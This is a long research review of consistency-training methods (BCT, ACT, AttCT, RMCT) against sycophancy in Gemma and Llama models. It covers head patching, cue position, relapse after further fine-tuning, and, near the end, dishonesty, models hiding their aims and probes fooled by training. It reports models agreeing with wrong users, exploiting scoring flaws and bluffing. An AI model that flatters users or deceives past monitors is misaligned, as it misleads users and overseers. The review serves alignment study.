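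A serious problem with the comparison to BCT is that BCT barely worked on this model. Gautam and colleagues measure sycophancy as the increase in the probability of the suggested answer when the cue is present. On one test, ACT cut that increase from 0.520 to 0.001, while after BCT it was 0.524. The direction they found for BCT therefore mostly reflects a training run that left sycophancy in place. The learning rate may have been too low. In later experiments on a smaller Gemma model, the best rate for BCT was 100 times the one in Gautam and colleagues' configuration.

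### The same heads after training

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, ran the methods on equal terms and used the reader and writer heads they had found earlier. They trained the instruct versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 1,213 multiple-choice questions that each began with a suggested answer. They then tested the models on 465 new questions, using the same kind of cue and five kinds absent from training.

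Besides BCT, ACT and AttCT, they tested rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), which uses reinforcement learning. RMCT samples many answers with and without the cue and rewards each cued answer by

reward = −(p − q)(y − p),

where p is the share of answers that name the cued option when the cue is present, q is the share without the cue, and y is 1 if this answer names the cued option and 0 if not. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.2, an answer that follows the cue earns −0.15 and any other earns 0.35. The pressure stops when the two shares are equal.

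The table shows how often each model caved, as a percentage of the questions it answered correctly without a cue.

| Method | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, new cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, new cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 42.1 |
| BCT | 11.6 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
| ACT | 24.1 | 47.9 | 23.6 | 32.6 |
| AttCT | 25.7 | 48.6 | 27.4 | 34.8 |
| RMCT | 9.1 | 28.2 | 4.2 | 18.8 |

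All four methods worked on the trained cue, but less well on new ones. Part of RMCT's success in Gemma came from the trained model's tendency to answer D, which it did on 54% of questions without a cue. Much of BCT's success in Gemma came simply from training on the model's own answers. A control with the same answers but no cues in the prompts achieved about two-thirds of BCT's reduction in caving on the trained cue, bringing it down to 23.7%. In Llama, the same control slightly increased caving.

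Gupta and colleagues then collected the questions on which each trained model still caved and repeated their patching test on those questions, using seven heads in Gemma and three in Llama. They had chosen these heads before any of this training.

| Share of caving that patching reversed | Before training | BCT | ACT | AttCT | RMCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 82% | 84% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
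| Llama | 65% | 60% | 68% | 69% | 81% |

Random heads in the same layers reversed at most 12%. The remaining errors therefore pass largely through the old heads, about as much as before training, whether the method trained on outputs or activations. This is compatible with the earlier evidence of different solutions, because loss curves and average directions don't measure these heads.

### What the remaining errors can show

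Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circuit stays in use, but their patching test covers only the questions on which the fix failed. Suppose a model caves on 100 questions before training and on 30 of them afterwards. One fix might weaken the heads' effect on all 100 questions, enough to prevent caving on 70. Another might turn the heads off on 70 questions and leave them unchanged on the other 30. In both cases, patching the heads would reverse most of the caving on the remaining 30. The test rules out a fix that destroyed the heads and makes it unlikely that new components replaced them, but it can't show what the heads do when the model answers correctly.

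Most of the remaining errors also come from cues that the models never saw in training. In Llama after BCT, only 34 of the 371 errors involved the trained cue, and patching reversed 85% of those 34. For every method in both models, patching reversed between 72% and 97% of trained-cue errors, so the result holds for the trained cue too. Some of these groups are very small, though: Llama had only five trained-cue errors left after RMCT.

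On questions where ACT or AttCT had stopped Gemma from following the trained cue, three reader heads attended to the cue about 20% less than before. On questions where Gemma still followed it, the drop was 2% or less. The heads kept about four-fifths of their attention to the cue even when the training worked, which fits a weakened signal better than an absent one. With BCT, the drop was nearly the same whether the training had worked (14%) or not (13%). This evidence is only correlational, and attention to a cue doesn't show how strongly a head then influences the answer.

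Researchers could test this more directly by taking questions that the fix had corrected and replacing the heads' outputs in the trained model with those from the original model's cued run. If the model caved again, its later layers would still be responding to the old signal. Researchers could then compare the size of that signal on the same questions before and after training. Gupta and colleagues did not run this test.

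### Where the fix sits

If the heads still work, something else must have changed. To find it, Gupta and colleagues divided each model's layers into four blocks: two before the circuit, one containing it and one after it. They copied the trained model's attention weights into the original model, one block at a time. This layer swap shows how much of the fix a block can produce alone. On questions where the original model caves, let c be the rate at which another model caves. Then

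share of the fix = (1 − c_mixed) / (1 − c_trained).

If the trained model does not cave on 60% of these questions and the mixed model does not cave on 42%, the block reproduces 0.42/0.60, or 70%, of the fix.

| Model and method | First block | Block just before the circuit | Circuit | After the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 49% | 71% | 29% | 3% |
| Gemma, ACT | 49% | 51% | 38% | 2% |
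| Gemma, AttCT | 60% | 60% | 18% | 0% |
| Llama, BCT | 71% | 72% | 28% | 25% |
| Llama, ACT | 73% | 70% | 11% | 8% |
| Llama, AttCT | 72% | 70% | 14% | 7% |

The shares in a row can add up to more than 100% because two blocks may each be enough to correct the same question. RMCT is missing because it also trained the MLP layers and the output step, which the swap doesn't copy.

For ACT and AttCT, most of the fix comes from earlier layers, which determine what the heads receive. The same is true of BCT in Gemma. This is evidence against the simplest kind of mask, in which the model still works out the sycophantic answer and late layers replace it. The same researchers found a similar pattern in assistant training, which seemed to increase caving mainly by changing what earlier layers pass to the heads.

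Llama after BCT is a partial exception. The layers after the circuit reproduce a quarter of the fix, so some of the correction may offset the heads' effect after they have acted. The one-quarter estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 15 to 36%, and comes from a single training run. Each of the two early blocks also reproduces over 70% of the fix.

Where a fix acts may depend on the methods as much as on the models. When Irpan and colleagues used ACT to train only the second half of Gemma 2 2B's layers, which includes the circuit, the model avoided the suggested answer 60% of the time, compared with 64% when they trained every layer. A fix can evidently work through changes to the later layers alone.

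### When the cue moves

Moving the cue is a simpler way to test whether the tendency survived. In training, Gupta and colleagues always placed it before the question. They then tested it in that position and in three others: just before the answer options, just after them, and at the end of the prompt. The table gives each original model's caving rate and the percentage by which each method reduced it. A negative number means caving increased.

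| | Before the question | Before the options | After the options | End of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, caving before training | 49.3 | 46.3 | 74.6 | 87.8 |
| Removed by BCT | 95.1 | 88.5 | 40.3 | 18.0 |
| Removed by ACT | 92.0 | 79.1 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
| Removed by AttCT | 91.2 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Removed by RMCT | 92.4 | 91.8 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama, caving before training | 38.1 | 40.3 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
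| Removed by BCT | 72.0 | 45.5 | −15.2 | −20.7 |
| Removed by ACT | 92.5 | 69.8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| Removed by AttCT | 92.0 | 66.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Removed by RMCT | 97.3 | 92.3 | 74.7 | 61.5 |

After ACT, Gemma's caving almost disappears when the cue is in its usual place. When the same sentence is at the end of the prompt, the model caves on about 80% of questions, down from 88%. This is stronger evidence that the tendency is still there than the patching result, because the test requires no intervention inside the model and covers far more than the fix's leftover errors.

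Among wordings and positions that had originally moved Llama by similar amounts, ACT removed 82% of caving when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them, so the greater initial strength of late cues doesn't explain the difference. New wordings in the trained position were about as easy to resist as wordings from training. RMCT in Llama is the real exception, as it kept most of its effect in every position. In Gemma, RMCT's apparent advantage with late cues disappeared under a stricter count that allowed for the trained model's tendency to choose D.

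One possible reason is that each token can draw only on earlier ones. A cue at the front can therefore influence the representation of the whole question, and a fix can work by preventing that influence. A cue at the end comes after the question, and the heads can read it almost directly. This explanation would fit the fix's location in early layers, but nobody has tested it.

### Correct cues lose their influence too

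Users are often right, so an ideal fix would stop a model from following wrong suggestions but let it keep following correct ones. To test this, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong without a cue, both before and after training. They added a cue before the options that named either the correct answer or another wrong one. The table shows how often the model gave the cued answer before and after training.

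| Method | Gemma, correct cue | Gemma, wrong cue | Llama, correct cue | Llama, wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Correct and wrong cues lost about the same amount of influence. The training objective makes this likely, since a model that ignores every cue satisfies it perfectly. Including correct cues in the training data does little to prevent this. BCT used Gemma's uncued answers as targets, and these disagreed with the cue on 144 of the 239 training questions that had a correct cue.

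The mechanism suggests the same conclusion. The earlier experiment on Gemma's attention showed that the heads that carry wrong cues also carry correct ones, so a fix that reduces what reaches these heads will tend to weaken good and bad hints together. To weaken only the bad hints, a model would need to compare the cue with what it knows about the question before the cue takes effect, and none of the four methods rewards a model for learning to do this.

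### Changing the training examples

Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT selective by changing its target answers. One variant, Bayes-BCT, assumes the cue is right with a fixed probability r. With four options and r = 0.8, it takes the model's probabilities without the cue, multiplies the cued option's by 0.8 and each of the others by 0.2/3, then rescales them to sum to 1. If the model gave the cued option a probability of 10% without the cue, the target is that option 57% of the time. If the model strongly favored another option, the target is usually still that option.

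A second variant, gold-gated BCT, uses the answer key to set the training targets. It keeps the model's own answer when that is correct, substitutes the correct answer when the model was wrong and the cue was right, and discards the remaining examples. Two other variants do not change the targets. Position-diverse BCT places the cue in all four positions during training. Response-only BCT calculates the loss on the answer alone, while the standard version here also includes the prompt. Response-only BCT also drops the general instruction data and uses a learning rate ten times higher.

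The table gives the results for Gemma, averaged over all four cue positions except in the last column.

| Version of BCT | Fall in following wrong cues (points) | Fall in following correct cues (points) | Caving removed at end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.4 | 38.4 | 18.0% |
| Bayes-BCT, r = 0.8 | 19.1 | 27.6 | 7.7% |
| Gold-gated | 22.9 | 24.3 | 3.7% |
| Position-diverse | 53.4 | 66.8 | 93.2% |
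| Response-only | 56.5 | 65.2 | 85.2% |

Better targets mostly weakened the fix. Training with more varied cue positions made it work in almost every position, but also made the models ignore correct cues in more positions. It also lowered Gemma's accuracy without a cue from 45.4% to 36.9%. In Llama, it removed 55.4% of caving when the cue was at the end of the prompt, where standard BCT had increased caving. With the cue at the front, it removed only 38.3%, compared with 72.0% for standard BCT.

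The dependence on position is thus partly a fault of the training examples, which developers can correct. Gupta and colleagues report no head patching for the position-diverse and response-only models. These two models suppress cues most broadly in Gemma, so they would be the most interesting ones to check for a circuit that is no longer used.

All the results come from two fairly small models that answered with a single letter, while BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason in writing first. The researchers recorded their predictions in advance, and 14 of 27 scored outcomes matched them. They correctly predicted that the heads would still carry Llama's remaining errors and that every method would weaken correct cues. The detailed comparisons of correct and wrong cues were exploratory.

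Other training objectives may do better. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), which Gupta and colleagues cite, used reinforcement learning with cues that were right half the time, and rewarded correct answers whether or not the cue was right. Its models kept their performance when the cue was right. Unlike consistency training, that reward does not encourage a model to ignore a cue that would help it.

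### Models that are already sycophantic

All these methods copy a model's behaviour on clean prompts, so they depend on that behaviour being good. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it isn't by giving open models various faults and then applying consistency training. To produce sycophancy, they trained models on about 20 problems in which a user correctly stated the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too.

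ACT then reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs and raised it by 18.8 percentage points on average. BCT reduced it in 7 of 20 runs and raised it by 10.0 points on average, though this increase was not statistically significant. But ACT reduced another induced fault, exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, by 55.2 points, and BCT reduced it by 48.5.

Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the starting models. An ordinary model usually answers a clean prompt well, but their models were already so sycophantic that the clean-prompt answers they were trained on were often sycophantic too. This doesn't fully account for the result, because the clean prompt in their published example asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and offers no opinion to agree with.

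How they paired the prompts may also have mattered. Their losses align the ends of the clean and wrapped prompts, but in the same example the wrapped prompt ends with the user's wrong working and a request to check it. The two endings share almost no text, so it is hard to tell what the model was being trained to keep constant. Their BCT also matched the model's predicted probabilities at those positions, whereas the usual version trains on a finished answer.

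The increase was also concentrated in base models. In Llama 3.1, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base models and changed it by −0.2 points in the instruct models. Developers are therefore less likely to see this effect if they apply the training to a finished assistant than if they apply it earlier. Africa and Mani measured only the models' answers, so their results don't show whether the added sycophancy ran through the same attention heads.

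## Whether further fine-tuning brings the behaviour back

After consistency training, the attention heads that carry a cue still produce most of the remaining errors, so later training might restore their old influence. This matters in practice because companies often fine-tune finished assistants, and anyone can do so when the weights are public. The recovery test imitates this by training the model further after consistency training.

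### How much a fast return proves

A return proves little by itself, since Africa and Mani needed only about 20 problems to make models confirm wrong answers. The informative measure is the saving, meaning how much less training a fixed model needs than a comparable model that never had the tendency:

saving = 1 − (steps the fixed model needs) / (steps the comparison model needs).

Both counts stop when the model caves on the same share of test questions, such as half. A saving of 0 means the fixed model learned the behaviour as if it were new, while a saving close to 1 means almost everything the behaviour needs was still in place.

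In a hypothetical example, a fix stopped model A from being sycophantic. Models B and C were never sycophantic. B received the same fix as A, and C received none.

| Invented model | Steps until it caves on half the questions | Steps to learn an unrelated habit |
|---|---|---|
| A: sycophantic, then fixed | 40 | 100 |
| B: never sycophantic, same fix | 100 | 100 |
| C: never sycophantic, no fix | 50 | 100 |

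Model A's saving is 60% compared with B (1 − 40/100), but only 20% compared with C. B is the better comparison because the fix taught both A and B to resist users, and retraining has to overcome that resistance in both. The last column shows whether A simply learns everything quickly. If A had also picked up the unrelated habit in 40 steps, its saving on sycophancy would not be evidence of anything specific to sycophancy.

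A model like B is hard to find for real sycophancy. Base models often give in when they read a question in plain text, so most language models have some of the tendency before any assistant training. Researchers could instead choose a behaviour that a model rarely shows, train one copy of the model to show it but not another, and give both copies the same fix. The copies would differ only in whether they had been trained to show the behaviour. But a behaviour learned from a few hundred examples may be easier to remove than one learned throughout pretraining.

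A saving of zero would not prove that the tendency was gone either, because retraining may first have to undo the suppression, as it did in the artificial-grammar experiment.

Retraining on harmless data instead tests whether a fix survives ordinary use. These data don't teach the unwanted behaviour, so its return is more surprising. The right comparison is the original model without the fix, given the same further training. Orgad and colleagues used the same kind of control when they retrained the final layer of both debiased models and models that had not been debiased.

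### Harmless data after consistency training

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's safety training even when the data are harmless and nobody intends it. Gupta and colleagues tested whether further fine-tuning also weakens the effects of consistency training. They took the Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B models they had trained with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT, and fine-tuned each on 2,000 general instruction examples for 125 steps, a single pass through the data. They gave the original models the same training.

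They defined the share of a fix that a model lost as

share lost = (caving after − caving before) / (original caving − caving before),

where "before" and "after" refer to the further training, and "original" is the model before any consistency training. Llama's caving after RMCT rose from 4.2% to 19.2%, and the original model had caved on 55.5% of questions. The share lost is therefore 15.0/51.3, or 29%. But the original Llama also became more sycophantic during the same fine-tuning, by 14.4 points. Subtracting that from the 15.0 leaves 0.6/51.3, or about 1%.

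| Model and fix | Caving before | Caving after | Share of fix lost | Share lost beyond the original's rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 49.0% | 58.9% | | |
| Gemma, BCT | 11.6% | 18.5% | 19% | −8% |
| Gemma, ACT | 24.1% | 33.0% | 36% | −4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 25.7% | 36.3% | 45% | 3% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 9.1% | 19.9% | 27% | 2% |
| Llama, original | 55.5% | 69.9% | | |
| Llama, BCT | 35.0% | 49.2% | 67% | −7% |
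| Llama, ACT | 23.6% | 43.4% | 62% | 16% |
| Llama, AttCT | 27.4% | 42.7% | 54% | 3% |
| Llama, RMCT | 4.2% | 19.2% | 29% | 1% |

After further fine-tuning, 55 to 81% of each fix survived in Gemma and 33 to 71% in Llama, by a simple measure that doesn't account for changes in the original models. But the original models also became more sycophantic, and the gap between them and the fixed models hardly changed. Accounting for this removes nearly all of the apparent relapse. The possible exception is ACT in Llama, which showed an extra loss in all three training runs, though the 95% interval runs from −2 to 35%. Gupta and colleagues had planned to report only the simple measure, and added the comparison with the original models as an exploratory analysis.

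The result also depends on whether the rise is measured in percentage points or odds. After RMCT, Llama's rate of caving rose by 15 points, about as much as the original model's, but it started much lower, so its odds of caving rose more than fivefold, compared with less than twofold in the original model. Odds are the more natural scale if a cue, a fix and later training each add to or subtract from the logits, as in the toy example at the start. On that scale, RMCT lost some of its protection in both models, while the rises after BCT in Llama and after ACT and AttCT in Gemma were close to those in the original models.

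Protection against cue types absent from training was less durable. ACT and AttCT had slightly reduced Gemma's caving on five such types. After the further fine-tuning, both models caved on those cues more often than the original model had at the start. Adjusted for the original model's own rise in caving, the loss of protection was 42% for ACT and 50% for AttCT. In Llama, it was about 30% for both ACT and RMCT. These figures come from an earlier scoring method that sometimes misread answers to prompts with solved examples, so they are less certain than the results for the trained cue.

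Two features of the design could make the fixes look more durable than they are. Gupta and colleagues froze the small matrices that held each fix and trained a second set on top, so the new training could counteract the fix but not overwrite it. The harmless examples also came from the same file as the instruction data in BCT's training, so BCT had already adapted to similar text. This may be why it lost so little in Gemma.

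### Why harmless data can raise sycophancy

The rise in the original models suggests that ordinary instruction data affect sycophancy. Yang and colleagues looked for the source of sycophancy by measuring how strongly different training sets activate a model's sycophancy directions. In every model they studied, the four most sycophantic sets were for supervised fine-tuning, the stage that uses ordinary instruction data.

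Preference data can have a similar effect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how preference training on neutral data from a real post-training pipeline passes on sycophantic agreement. The researchers did not screen out every reference to the behaviour, so a few relevant examples may have contributed. Either way, a developer who saw sycophancy return after such training could easily blame a weak fix when the new data had taught the behaviour again.

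Some harmless fine-tuning examples probably weaken an alignment fix more than others. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that examples undo safety training most when their answers differ most from what the aligned model would have written. If the model already gives an answer a high probability, training on it barely changes the weights.

The other available test on sycophancy fits this account. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a version of Qwen trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, not to affirm users' false beliefs. They then fine-tuned the models for 100 steps on the models' own honest answers to related questions. Agreement with false beliefs rose only from 1.1% to 2.2% in QwQ and from 4.9% to 5.8% in the other model. Gupta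 and colleagues used data from other models, which was probably less like what the models they trained would have written. The two tests also differ in model size, prompts and amount of training, so the source of the answers may not explain the difference in results.

### Retraining on sycophancy itself

Retraining on the unwanted behaviour gave a very different result. Most of Tang and Khanna's test prompts began with a system prompt (a developer's instructions, placed before the conversation) instructing the model to keep the user happy by agreeing. The user then suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question. For training, they kept questions that the model answered correctly without this pressure but incorrectly with it.

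Tang and Khanna compared two main fixes. The first trained the model to give the same answer and reasoning under pressure as it gave without it, which is essentially BCT's target. The second added a short passage to the model's reasoning, describing the pressure and a decision to answer on the merits. This second fix also included ordinary system-prompt tasks, to keep the model following legitimate instructions. They then briefly retrained the fixed models on examples of sycophantic answers and tested them on other questions.

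| Model and fix | Wrong agreement before the fix | After the fix | After brief retraining on sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, same answer as without pressure | 71.1% | 1.1% | 78.8% |
| QwQ, pressure noted in the reasoning | 71.1% | 2.9% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek model, same answer as without pressure | 63.1% | 4.9% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek model, pressure noted in the reasoning | 63.1% | 6.8% | 77.7% |

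An automatic matcher produced these percentages. An audit confirmed that the behaviour had returned, though the matcher overstated how much. The retraining used questions that neither fix had covered, so the models had not simply memorized old answers.

Tang and Khanna call the removal shallow. To compare relapse with learning the behaviour from scratch, they gave a similar brief retraining to the models without a fix and looked only at questions on which those models had originally held firm. The retraining made QwQ cave on 44% of these questions and the DeepSeek model on 31%, both well below the rates at which the fixed models relapsed.

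This comparison is weaker than it looks because the two rates cover different questions. QwQ caved on most questions before the fix, so the ones on which it held firm were probably the hardest to make it cave on. The fixed model's rate covers all the questions, including those on which it had caved easily. A fairer comparison would use the same questions for both models and compare the fixed model with one that had never caved. Tang and Khanna's figures are consistent with a large saving but don't measure one.

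The system prompt also makes the result harder to interpret, because it instructs the model to agree. A model that has learned to ignore that instruction may need only a few examples to start following it again, even if it has no tendency to agree without it. Tang and Khanna's first fix also reduced sycophancy when they left out the system prompt, from 8.8% to zero in QwQ and from 16.9% to 3.9% in the DeepSeek model. They did not report whether retraining brought back this unprompted sycophancy, which is closer to what developers usually try to fix.

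There is little direct evidence on whether sycophancy returns after further fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues studied two fairly small models that answered with a single letter. The only similar test they know of for this kind of training is Tang and Khanna's, which used two larger models that were mostly told to agree. Neither study included a comparison model that had never been sycophantic.

### What changed inside the retrainable models

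Tang and Khanna also examined their models' activations after the first fix. At the last token of the prompt, a probe still distinguished prompts with the pressure from those without it, with 0.93 to 0.99 accuracy. In an early layer, the direction that separated the two kinds of prompt was nearly the same as before the fix. In a late layer, the average position of the pressured prompts along the original direction had changed sign, from +176 to −171 in QwQ and from +210 to −126 in the DeepSeek model.

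Tang and Khanna infer that the fixed models still detect the pressure and that the fix adds an opposing shift in late layers, which a little retraining can cancel. This resembles the masking view of how a fix works. It differs from the result of Gupta and colleagues' layer swaps, where most of the correction came from layers before the heads that carry the cue. But Tang and Khanna measured the late shift without removing or restoring it, so they did not show that it causes the honest answers. A change in early layers could also produce a late shift.

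The probe for pressure doesn't measure the tendency to agree. Tang and Khanna also trained a probe to predict which questions the original model would give in on. Its AUROC was at most 0.68 for QwQ and 0.58 for the DeepSeek model, so they did not use it to look for a remaining tendency to agree. Aamir and Bin Adil reported a similar failure with two much smaller models.

### When slow recovery misleads

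How quickly a behaviour returns also depends on details that have little to do with the tendency itself. Tang and Khanna merged the matrices that held QwQ's fix into its main weights before retraining. This should have left the model's behaviour almost exactly the same, but at the same point in retraining, its rate of wrong agreement was only 2 to 3%, compared with 65% for the unmerged version. With somewhat more retraining, the merged model's rate rose to 88%. Stopping at the first measurement could have led a researcher to conclude that only the unmerged version had kept the tendency. A recovery test must therefore track the behaviour throughout retraining and compare models whose weights are stored and trained in the same way.

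Developers can also train a model to resist retraining. Tang and Khanna added a term to the first fix that simulated retraining on sycophancy and rewarded the model for remaining honest afterwards. After brief retraining, wrong agreement was 4.0% in QwQ and 10.7% in the DeepSeek model, compared with 65% and 83% without the added term. The protection failed in QwQ after longer retraining and in both models after more aggressive retraining. It worked best against the kind of retraining it had simulated, so the slow return of sycophancy is evidence of a specific defence and does not show that the tendency had gone.

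The defence also made the models use their context less. QwQ's reasoning mentioned the user in 7% of cases, compared with 34% under the ordinary version of the fix and almost 100% before any fix. A developer who chose fixes only by how slowly the behaviour returned could end up with a model that uses its instructions less.

### Elasticity

A more general explanation for fast recovery is that later training tends to pull a model back toward what it learned in pretraining. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this elasticity. Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, since a model that predicts the next token well can encode a text in fewer bits. They therefore treat a model as a compressor whose limited capacity is shared among several datasets. They argue that when the model is trained on a small new dataset, compression worsens most for the datasets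 that make up the smallest share of the training data.

In their formula, the loss of fit to each older dataset is inversely proportional to its size:

size of pretraining data × loss of fit to it ≈ size of alignment data × loss of fit to it.

Suppose a model saw a trillion tokens in pretraining and a billion in alignment training. Further training on other data would then worsen its fit to the alignment data about a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer one stretches less under the same pull.

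The derivation makes the strong assumptions that the datasets are independent, that their contents follow a particular statistical distribution, and that the model is trained on all of them together. But developers train on datasets in sequence, and the last one can have a large influence despite its small size. The theory therefore suggests a direction of change but can't predict how much of a given fix will survive further fine-tuning.

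Ji and colleagues tested two consequences. For the first, they saved three successive copies of a model during fine-tuning and trained the copies on one another's answers. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 compared with 0.1721. The earlier copies' answers may also have been easier to predict, which would lower the loss without any pull toward pretraining.

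For the second, they trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. One version used safe and unsafe replies, and the other used positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The initial decline was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

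A model that starts with a better score has more to lose, which could explain a faster drop but not a worse final score. The experiment still doesn't measure whether having learned the unwanted behaviour before makes it quicker to relearn, because the second round of data taught that behaviour directly and there was no comparison model without it. Neither task involved sycophancy.

Elasticity, the pull back toward pretraining, would affect some kinds of sycophancy differently from others. Base models abandon correct answers more often than finished assistants do, so elasticity should bring this kind of caving back. When giving advice, however, base models were less sycophantic than finished assistants in Yang and colleagues' tests, so there elasticity should help a fix last. A recovery test covering both kinds could check this prediction.

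### Forgotten facts and forgotten habits

Researchers in machine unlearning, who try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, have dealt with the same problem for longer. Tang and Khanna cite several studies in which supposedly forgotten knowledge returned after fine-tuning on a few related examples, or even unrelated ones. Deeb and Roger (2024), for instance, fine-tuned models on facts other than the ones they tested.

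That design works well for facts. Suppose a model can no longer give 100 birthdays after unlearning, and a researcher retrains it on 50 of them. If the model then gives the other 50 correctly, it can't have learned them from the retraining data, so it must have kept them in some form.

The same argument doesn't work for sycophancy, because agreeing with the user is a single habit that applies to any question. A model that learns it from trivia about cities can use it on trivia about animals. Tang and Khanna found that wrong agreement returned on new questions, which shows that the models relearned a general habit but not that they had stored it. Recovery studies of sycophancy therefore need a comparison model, whereas studies of facts often don't.

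Filtering pretraining data might be more durable than a later fix, since a model can't keep facts it never saw. Ji and colleagues suggest that cleaning these data makes a model's final behaviour easier to shape, but they consider it expensive and did not test it. In their theory, pretraining data has the larger pull on the model, and cleaning it would at least stop that pull from favouring the unwanted behaviour.

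It is less clear what a developer should filter out to prevent sycophancy. The attention heads that carry a user's wrong suggestion also carry correct hints, and a model can learn to use hints by training on almost any text in which earlier words help predict later ones. Removing flattering dialogue would probably leave this ability in place. Tice and colleagues had more success adding documents about well-behaved AI, and the effect lasted through long assistant training. That training was harmless, so their result doesn't show how either model would respond to retraining on sycophancy.

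### Other explanations for a fast return

The quick return of sycophancy does not prove that the model had stored the tendency. A capable assistant can already agree with users, because it has to when they are right. Retraining may only need to change when it agrees, and any capable model might learn that from a few examples. The best control is the one in the invented example, a model that was never sycophantic but received the same fix. If it became sycophantic as fast as the formerly sycophantic model, general capability would be enough to explain the return. Teaching both models an unrelated habit would show whether the formerly sycophantic one had become easier to train in general.

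Sycophancy may also have returned quickly because the fix was too small, since a few hundred steps of training may be easy to reverse whatever they taught. This is a weaker objection to the masking view, because if undoing a small change to the weights brings sycophancy back, the rest of the weights still contained what the behaviour needed. But the result would apply only to small fixes, and a longer one might remove more. Researchers could test this by repeating the recovery test after different amounts of corrective training.

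Tang and Khanna made a limited version of this comparison in QwQ. They trained one version of the first fix for nearly five times as long and another with adapter matrices of four times the rank, which can make a more complex change to the weights. After the same retraining, wrong agreement reached 65% in the standard version, 73% in the longer-trained version and 82% in the higher-rank version. Neither change made the fix last longer. Both versions used the same examples and target answers as the standard one, so a fix with more varied data might still do better.

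Checking whether the returned behaviour uses the old attention heads probably wouldn't settle the question, because a model that learned sycophancy from nothing would probably use them too, as the briefly trained Llama base model largely did. A more useful test would be whether the behaviour returns with less fine-tuning after fixes that leave those heads with a stronger push toward the cued answer.

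## Whether the findings carry over to dishonesty

Almost all the evidence so far concerns sycophancy. Developers also train models on corrected examples to make them honest, and this could likewise leave the old tendency in place. That is harder to test than with sycophancy, because a researcher first has to establish what the model represents as true.

A model is dishonest when it asserts something that its own activations represent as false, and only mistaken when it asserts a falsehood that they represent as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) similarly separates honesty from accuracy, and on its questions larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

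Sycophancy overlaps with dishonesty but isn't the same thing. Suppose a model tells a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney.

| What the activations mark as true | Why the model says "Sydney" | What this is |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | It learned the wrong fact | Error |
| Canberra | The user said Sydney | Sycophancy and dishonesty |
| Canberra | Its instructions tell it to mislead the user | Dishonesty |
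| No city clearly | The user said Sydney, and it would otherwise have guessed Melbourne | Sycophancy |

Researchers often infer what a model believes from the answers it gives when nothing pushes it to lie. Tang and Khanna, for instance, call an answer deceptive if it contradicts the one the model gives in a neutral context. By that definition, a model that drops its correct answer about the T-Rex when a user expresses doubt is deceptive, even if it does not aim to mislead anyone.

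### Why the test is harder

The output test is less informative for dishonesty than for sycophancy. Smith and Chughtai (2025) describe a common argument that a model capable enough at concealing its aims would behave almost exactly like an honest model. A model that learned to hide its aims better during training could therefore pass the same checks as one that became honest.

The decoding test is a poor measure of whether a fix has worked, because an honest model still has to represent falsehoods, so a truth probe should keep working after a successful fix. A better measure is how often the model asserts something that the probe marks as false. A drop in this rate means the model has become more honest only if its answers changed to match its activations. The rate can also drop because the activations changed to match the answers.

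*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows how activations can move when training makes a model dishonest. A 3-billion-parameter model read some facts and rules and judged whether a conclusion followed from them. It earned a sure reward for saying that the conclusion followed, even without a proof. To earn a reward for saying that it didn't, the model had to list everything that did follow, and a program checked the list. The model's lists passed 77% of the time. If a correct list earns a reward of 1, then a sure reward well above 0.77 makes it more rewarding, on average, to say that a conclusion follows even when it doesn't. Under such rewards, the model learned to say that almost every conclusion followed.

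Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to detect whether a conclusion really followed, and they kept the probe fixed afterward. In ten models that had learned to bluff, its AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99. But false conclusions now scored so much higher that the probe, at its original cutoff, classified 55 to 98% of them as true.

For example, suppose the cutoff is 5, true conclusions score 8 and 9, and false ones score 1 and 2. Training then raises the true ones to 11 and 12 and the false ones to 6 and 7. The probe still ranks every true conclusion above every false one, but all four now score above the cutoff. A researcher who counted mismatches would find no dishonesty in this model.

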